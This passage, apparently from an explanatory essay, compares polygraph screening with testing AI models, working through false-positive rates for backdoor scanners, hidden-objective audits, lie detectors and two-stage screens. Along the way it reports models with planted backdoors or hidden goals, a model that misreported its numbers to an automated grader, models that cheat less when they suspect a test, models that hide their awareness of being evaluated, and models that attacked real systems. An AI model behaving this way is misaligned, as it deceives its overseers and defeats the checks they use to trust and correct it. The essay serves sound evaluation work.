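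The correction rescales the change in each model's weights to a standard size before comparing them. The original scanner flagged two of six clean models, and the corrected one flagged none. In the same run of 50 suspect models, it still detected every backdoor. But the six clean models include the two that revealed the problem, so they are not an independent test of the correction. People who fine-tune models also vary the data, the length of training and the parts of the model they change, and any of these could cause false alarms that nobody has noticed yet.

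A threshold at the highest clean score also has a built-in false positive rate. Suppose that *n* clean models set the threshold and another clean model arrives from the same source. Before anyone sees the scores, each of the *n* + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest one, so the chance that the new model exceeds the threshold is

1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

For one architecture, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Khilar had only one clean model to set the threshold, so the chance of wrongly flagging another clean model was one in two. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 would take 999 clean models, all typical of the clean models the scanner will be used on.

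Khilar's largest models had about half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. Another weight-based detector that Khilar cites had an accuracy index of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Its thresholds did not carry over from one size to the other.

### Methods that always name a suspect

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, look for backdoors in classifiers by testing each category as the attacker's possible target. For each category, they train a small add-on that pushes the model towards that answer. If a backdoor already produces that answer, the add-on should need to change the model only slightly, and in a way that fits well with the existing weights. The method ranks the categories on these two properties and picks the top one, so it would pick a category even if the model were clean.

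As a safeguard, Arazzi and Nocera run the test twice, once with real examples of each category and once with artificial examples generated from the model itself. If both runs pick the same category, the researchers treat the result as reliable. If not, they widen the list of suspected categories. They argue that a method does less damage to clean models if it need not act when the result is uncertain. In a trial on 89 models with backdoors, the two runs agreed on about 70 percent of the models, and the category they picked was right in 98.4 percent of those cases.

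All 89 models had a backdoor, so this trial does not show how often the two runs would agree on a clean one. If each run picked at random from a classifier's 10 categories, they would agree one time in 10. The real rate could be higher because both runs examine the same weights, and a natural weakness could lead both to the same category.

### What a small clean sample can prove

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searches language models for trigger words and reports that it detects at least 98.3 percent of backdoors. This figure is its recall, also called sensitivity. A scanner that flagged every model would have a recall of 100 percent, so the false positive rate has to be measured separately on clean models.

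Suppose that such a test covers 15 clean models and the scanner flags none. If its true false positive rate is *p*, and the models are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 15 times. At a true rate of 5 percent, that chance is 46 percent, so a clean record would be unremarkable. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, set the chance equal to 5 percent. For *n* clean models:

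(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 15 models, the limit *p* is 18 percent. The table gives the limit for other sample sizes and what each would mean for the company with 9,990 clean models.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest compatible false positive rate | False alarms among 9,990 clean models at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 3,930 |
| 15 | 18% | 1,810 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
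| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

For all but the smallest samples, the limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Showing that a rate is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. If the scanner flags one of them, the number needed rises to about 4,700.

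The largest TrojAI round had 2,664 models, including the poisoned ones. The rounds for large language models had far fewer. Two teams achieved a perfect accuracy index of 1.00 in the April 2024 round, but the test set had only 12 models. If six of them were clean, a scanner that correctly labelled all six as clean could still have a false positive rate of 39 percent.

The backdoors in that round were also unusually easy to find, because the testers had trained the models to answer fixed phrases with fixed text. A model whose trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer" supplied the last two words whenever it was prompted with "mercury". Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues regard backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem.

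A small sample can more easily show that a scanner is bad than that it is good. If a scanner flagged 12 of 48 clean models, its false-positive rate would probably be between about 14 and 40 percent, and even the low end of that range is too high for screening a large collection.

The calculation assumes that the clean models are independent and typical of those the scanner will be used on. Three thousand models fine-tuned with one recipe would provide good evidence about that recipe but almost none about others, as the results for the models with the lower learning rate showed. Training thousands of large models in many different ways just to test a scanner would be very expensive.

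A company that hosts models can more easily run the scanner on its own collection. When backdoors are rare, the share of all models flagged is close to the scanner's false positive rate, for the same reason that the share of Defense Department employees who failed the polygraph was close to the polygraph's. If the scanner flags 30 of 10,000 models, it cannot have wrongly flagged more than 30, so its false positive rate on that collection is about 0.3 percent at most. The company only needs to know that nearly all the models are clean, not which ones. This method does not measure how many backdoors the scanner misses.

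### Audits for an unknown fault

A backdoor scanner looks for one kind of fault, while investigators in an auditing exercise receive a model and try to find an undisclosed fault by any means available. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model for such an exercise to exploit errors in the systems that grade AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered the hidden aim. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its replies, while the other three could also examine its weights and training data.

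All four teams investigated the same model, which had a hidden aim. The exercise therefore measured sensitivity, from a very small sample, and did not measure the false positive rate. AuditBench has the same limitation. Each of its 56 models has a planted behaviour, so an investigator's success rate on them does not show how often that investigator would report a fault in a clean model.

Investigators in these exercises have to identify the specific fault, which makes lucky guesses less likely to succeed. A random pick from the 14 behaviours in AuditBench would be right one time in 14. This requirement does not protect a clean model, because an investigator who expects to find a fault may settle on the most plausible candidate. Ordinary models offer plenty of candidates, since any large model is likely to have some natural weaknesses, and the unaltered Llama model that Cooney and colleagues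 questioned even generated a claim that it had a hidden objective.

For a developer with a few leading models, the usefulness of an audit could depend on the missing figure, which is how often auditors report a hidden aim in a clean model. Suppose 10 percent of models have a hidden aim and an audit finds 75 percent of such aims. A report of a hidden aim would then be correct 81 percent of the time if auditors also reported one in 2 percent of clean models, but only 29 percent of the time if they did so in 20 percent of clean models. Fourteen audits of clean models with no hidden aim reported would be enough to rule out a rate as high as 20 percent, as long as the auditors did not know which models were clean. Showing that the rate was below 2 percent would take about 150 such audits.

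## When repeated and follow-up tests can rescue a screen

Doctors screen for cancer with cheap, moderately accurate tests, such as mammograms and blood tests for prostate-specific antigen. They set the threshold to catch most cancers and accept that many of the people they flag will not have the disease. A biopsy, which costs more and is more invasive, then shows which of the flagged patients have cancer. The National Research Council calls this serial screening. US agencies use the polygraph in a similar way, investigating further when someone fails and usually not when someone passes. But the council's committee knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph that could serve as the second stage, as the biopsy does for cancer.

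An agency can investigate everyone who fails, but that is slow and expensive. As the committee understood it, these investigations at the Department of Energy almost always cleared the employee, unless the employee had admitted something during the examination. Investigating this way removes the false alarms, but it may also clear any spy who doesn't confess.

### A second test for the people who fail

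Suppose the laboratory with 10 spies among 10,000 employees had a better test that catches 80 percent of spies and flags only 1 percent of loyal employees. The agency gives everyone the polygraph first. As before, the polygraph catches 80 percent of spies and flags 16 percent of loyal employees, so eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail. Only they take the better test. If the errors of the two tests are independent, about six spies and 16 loyal employees fail both. More than one in four of those who fail both is a spy, compared with one in 200 of those who fail the polygraph.

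For independent tests in sequence, the National Research Council explains, the sensitivities multiply and so do the false positive rates:

combined sensitivity = 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64

combined false positive rate = 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.0016

The false positive rate falls by a factor of 100, while the sensitivity falls by only a fifth. But almost four of the 10 spies now escape, two because they pass the polygraph and the rest because they pass the better test. A follow-up can't catch a spy who passed the polygraph. If the agency sets the polygraph's threshold to catch only 20 percent of spies, even a perfect second test will find no more than two of the 10.

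If the tests' errors are independent and their thresholds are fixed, the order of the tests doesn't change who fails both, but it changes how many people take the better test. All 10,000 take it if it comes first, but only the 1,606 who fail the polygraph take it if it comes second. The committee found no research on where in a sequence the polygraph would be most useful.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

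The calculation changes if the same people tend to get the wrong result on both tests. The table shows who is left after the second test, first if the two tests' errors are independent and then if they overlap as much as possible.

| Second test | Spies left | Loyal employees left | Share who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph again, independent errors | 6.4 | 256 | 2.4% |
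| Polygraph again, same errors | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Better test, independent errors | 6.4 | 16 | 29% |
| Better test, same errors | 8 | 100 | 7.4% |

Repeating a polygraph that makes the same mistakes each time achieves nothing. Following it with a better test still helps even if the two tests' mistakes overlap completely, but the result is the same as giving everyone the better test alone, so the polygraph saves money without adding evidence.

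An agency therefore cannot predict the outcome without knowing how often the second test flags loyal employees who failed the first. In the example, this rate is 1 percent if the errors are independent and about 6 percent if they overlap completely. A study of the second test on ordinary employees would not measure this rate.

Polygraph errors probably overlap from one test to the next. The student with the Romanian roommate would have had the same worry at a second examination. According to the National Research Council, at least one agency follows a positive polygraph test with another of a somewhat different kind. But someone who fears a false accusation may fear it during both tests.

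Agreement between examiners can be misleading for the same reason. When several examiners score a chart independently, averaging their scores tends to cancel out their individual mistakes. But if they all follow the same faulty scoring instructions, they will agree more often and be less accurate.

A follow-up on an AI model can go wrong if it relies on the model's own account. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests that gave Claude Fable 5.2 chances to cheat. An automated grader flagged some of the runs. After skimming them, peralice at first took the flags for false positives, because the model's explanations made the grader look buggy. A closer look at the code showed that the grader was right and that the model had misreported the numbers its solutions used.

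A second test helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. For example, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that reasons before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to questions about self-interest and other traits looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice. But measurements of its internal activity shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, and when Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the answers shifted too. Asking more questions with the reasoning on would have missed the shift again.

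### Counting the flags on one model

A tester can also combine many results from a single model. Suppose a model lies in 1 percent of its responses, and a detector catches 73 percent of lies and flags 1 percent of honest responses. The detector's rates are the corrected ones that Cooney and colleagues found for the Apollo probe on role-played lies. In 10,000 responses, the detector would flag 73 of the 100 lies and 99 of the 9,900 honest responses, or 172 in all. An honest model would get about 100 flags.

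Fewer than half of the 172 flags are correct, so no single flag is good evidence of a lie, but the total is much better evidence. An honest model's count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, so 172 is more than seven standard deviations above its expected value. An honest model would reach 172 by chance less than once in a billion attempts. The tester can therefore conclude that the model lies without knowing which responses are lies.

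To see why repetition works, let *n* be the number of responses, *q* the share that are lies, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. The extra flags caused by lying and the random variation are:

extra flags = *n* × *q* × (*s* − *f*)

standard deviation for an honest model = √(*n* × *f* × (1 − *f*))

The number of extra flags grows in proportion to *n*, but the variation grows only with the square root of *n*. Quadrupling the number of responses therefore doubles the number of extra flags relative to the variation.

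This reasoning assumes that the tester knows how often the detector flags this particular model when it is honest. Suppose this rate ranges from 0.5 to 2 percent across honest models, perhaps because they differ in style or training. Honest models would get between 50 and 200 flags in 10,000 responses, so a model with 172 would not stand out. More responses would not help, because with a million, the lying model would get about 17,200 flags and the honest ones between 5,000 and 20,000. If the detector flags 1 percent of a model's honest responses, the model would have to lie in about 1.4 percent of all its responses to get more flags than any honest model.

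Counting flags also fails when the behaviour is rare. If the model lies once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing no lies. Even if the tester knew exactly how often honest responses are flagged, they would need about 1.7 billion responses for the lies to raise the number of flags by three standard deviations.

For rare behaviour, a follow-up test is more useful than a larger count. A million responses from this model would contain about 10 lies, and the detector would flag seven of them along with 10,000 honest responses. Running an independent second test on the flagged responses, one that catches 80 percent of lies and flags 1 percent of honest responses, would leave about six lies and 100 false alarms, few enough for people to read. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts had the same two-stage structure.

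The responses also have to be independent. Suppose the tester gets 10,000 responses by asking 100 questions 100 times each, and the detector always reacts to the wording of two questions. An honest model would get 200 flags from those two questions alone, more than the lying model in the example. Kaplan wrote six versions of each of 30 questions on self-interest and treated the results as 30 independent observations instead of 180. Kaplan also cites Messing (2026), which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. If the standard error in the example were 60 percent too small, the difference of seven standard deviations would shrink to less than three.

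### What AI testers have that polygraph examiners did not

A polygraph examination takes hours, and people's reactions fade as an examiner repeats a question. A tester can put the same question to a model thousands of times, each time using a fresh copy with no memory of the earlier tests. Repeated testing is therefore more practical with models than with people, but it cannot remove an error that every copy shares.

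Identical copies also make controlled experiments possible. To investigate the incidents in which its models had attacked real systems, Anthropic restarted copies from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence available to them. One model, used for internal research, had originally stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. It carried on in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when investigators made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An agency investigating a spy can't rerun events to find out what the spy would have done if a single fact had been different.

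Testers with access to a model's internals can measure its activity as well as read its answers, and can change that activity and observe the effects. Outsiders often don't have this access, so they may have to rely on the answers alone, and in Kaplan's experiment the answers concealed the change. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and independent evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control.

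Researchers can also plant known faults in an AI model. The nearest equivalent for the polygraph was a volunteer acting out espionage for an afternoon. Kaplan varied the share of harmful advice in a model's training to check how large a change had to be for the questions to detect it. Kaplan also compared two sets of answers from the same unaltered model and, as expected, found no difference.

This kind of comparison avoids the problem that honest models differ in how often a detector flags them. A company that trusts an earlier version of a model can compare the two versions on the same questions. If the detector has the same weaknesses with both, its errors largely cancel out. In the earlier example, 172 flags against 100 would be a difference of more than four standard deviations, even allowing for random variation in both counts. But the developer of an entirely new model may have no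 trusted version for comparison. Kaplan's method also detects shifts of a few percentage points, so it is unsuitable for behaviour that appears once in 100,000 responses.

A false alarm about an AI model also usually does less harm than one about an employee, because a developer can release the model once investigators have cleared it, while an innocent employee may lose a career. Developers can therefore set a threshold that flags more models in many of their pre-release tests. The case for such a threshold is weaker when a monitor interrupts customers' work or when a delay of several weeks is expensive.

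AI testers have an equivalent of the biopsy for some problems but not for others. If a monitor flags a run because the model may have attacked a real company, investigators can check the company's records. They have no comparable way to confirm that a model has a hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly contribute to an audit alongside other tools. But they think current methods are far from able to support a claim such as 95 percent confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

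### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make many different tests fail for the same reason. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test may pass a simulated hacking exercise, a set of questions about its aims and an automated audit. Repeating the tests would measure more precisely how it behaves when tested, but would not show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

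The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This figure is like a sensitivity without a false positive rate, because it doesn't show how often the model considers the same possibility in real tasks. If it does so in 96 percent of those too, its behaviour in tests could still be a fair guide to its behaviour in use. If it rarely does, the tests may be measuring something different, but only if the thought of being tested changes what the model does.

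peralice measured such a change by adding one line to a test in which models tended to cheat, telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single test environment. If they hold more widely, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 in settings that were obviously tests could underestimate its cheating by a factor of about five.

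Other evidence is more reassuring. Kaplan cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. In Kaplan's experiments, the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change as the others. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, points out that awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse.

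Evaluators can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the think tank IAPS, cites the UK institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed that it was aware of being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often, 72 percent of the time, but disclosed its awareness more often, in 11 percent of interactions.

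A calculation shows how much this could weaken the evidence from a series of passes. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden goal, and each test flags 80 percent of models that have one and 16 percent of honest models. In the last column, half of the models with a hidden goal recognise every test and get the same results as an honest model.

| Tests passed | Chance of a hidden goal, independent errors | Chance if half recognise every test |
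|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 5.3% |

Further passes would never lower the chance in the last column below about 5.3 percent, because the models that recognise every test would keep passing. The one-half is an assumption, and nobody knows the true share. But a tester who assumes it is zero will become far too confident after a few passes.

The polygraph has no equivalent problem, because examinees know they are being tested and the method depends on their knowing. An AI lie detector that openly asks a model whether it has lied may also work when the model knows it is being tested. Tests that wait for a model to misbehave are at greater risk, because a model that recognizes the test can behave well throughout and leave nothing to detect.

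Access to a model's internals may help here. In an experiment Kaplan describes, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. But they had planted the fault themselves, so they knew what success would look like. With a new model, a tester would have to judge whether the adjustment had removed the model's awareness of the test or only the visible signs of it.

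Sometimes an evaluator is right to give no verdict. Kaplan notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. This refusal is more informative than a pass would have been, as long as nobody counts it as a pass.

### What a screening result should state

The statement "The scan found 22 suspicious models" means little by itself. Suppose a company with 10,000 hosted models uses two independent scans with the same error rates as the two tests in the laboratory example. It could report the result like this:

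| Item | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 models fine-tuned by outside users |
| Assumed base rate | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 |
| False positive rate | 16% on the first scan, 0.16% on both, measured on clean models typical of the collection |
| Follow-up | About 1,600 second scans, then between 17 and 80 full investigations |
| Share of final positives that are correct | 4% at the lowest base rate, 29% at 1 in 1,000, 80% at the highest |
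| Effect of a pass | Multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 0.36 |

The base rate should be stated with the population it describes, since a figure for models uploaded by strangers would be misleading for models from a company's own staff. It has to be a range because nobody knows the true value. Trying different base rates hardly changed the conclusion for the polygraph, but it does here, because a model that fails both scans is probably clean at the low end of the range and probably has a backdoor at the high end.

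The company should measure the combined false positive rate by running both scans on the same clean models. Multiplying the two separate rates would give too low a figure if both scans tend to flag the same clean models. Measuring a rate this low takes thousands of clean models.

It also helps to say how the company estimated what the scans miss. When the UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for models cheating in its tests, it reported checking the monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, and described its results as a lower bound. Even that check may overstate how much the monitor catches, since cheating that people can find by hand may also be easier for a monitor to detect.

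If the test concerns behaviour, testers should also report what kind of evaluation awareness they checked for. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead if they leave this out. For instance, a model may recognise a test's format without changing its behaviour.

To decide whether the screen is worth running, someone has to know what the follow-up costs. For the polygraph, the National Research Council sketches a table that compares several policies, including no screening and a cheaper interview without the machine. The table would list the number of people screened, the cost, the spies remaining, the false accusations and the security violations under each policy. The company could likewise compare running both scans with running only the better one, or with spending the same money on checking where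 its models came from.

Testers should also report what a pass rules out. Suppose they know that a detector flags 1 percent of an honest model's responses, and a new model gets 100 flags in 10,000 responses. The new model could still be lying in roughly 0.3 percent of them. The result would also provide almost no evidence against a model that lies once in 100,000 responses.

A model can pass two-scan screening either by passing the first scan or by failing it and passing the second. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a model that passes the first scan has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of having a backdoor. A model that fails the first scan and passes the second has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same as before testing.
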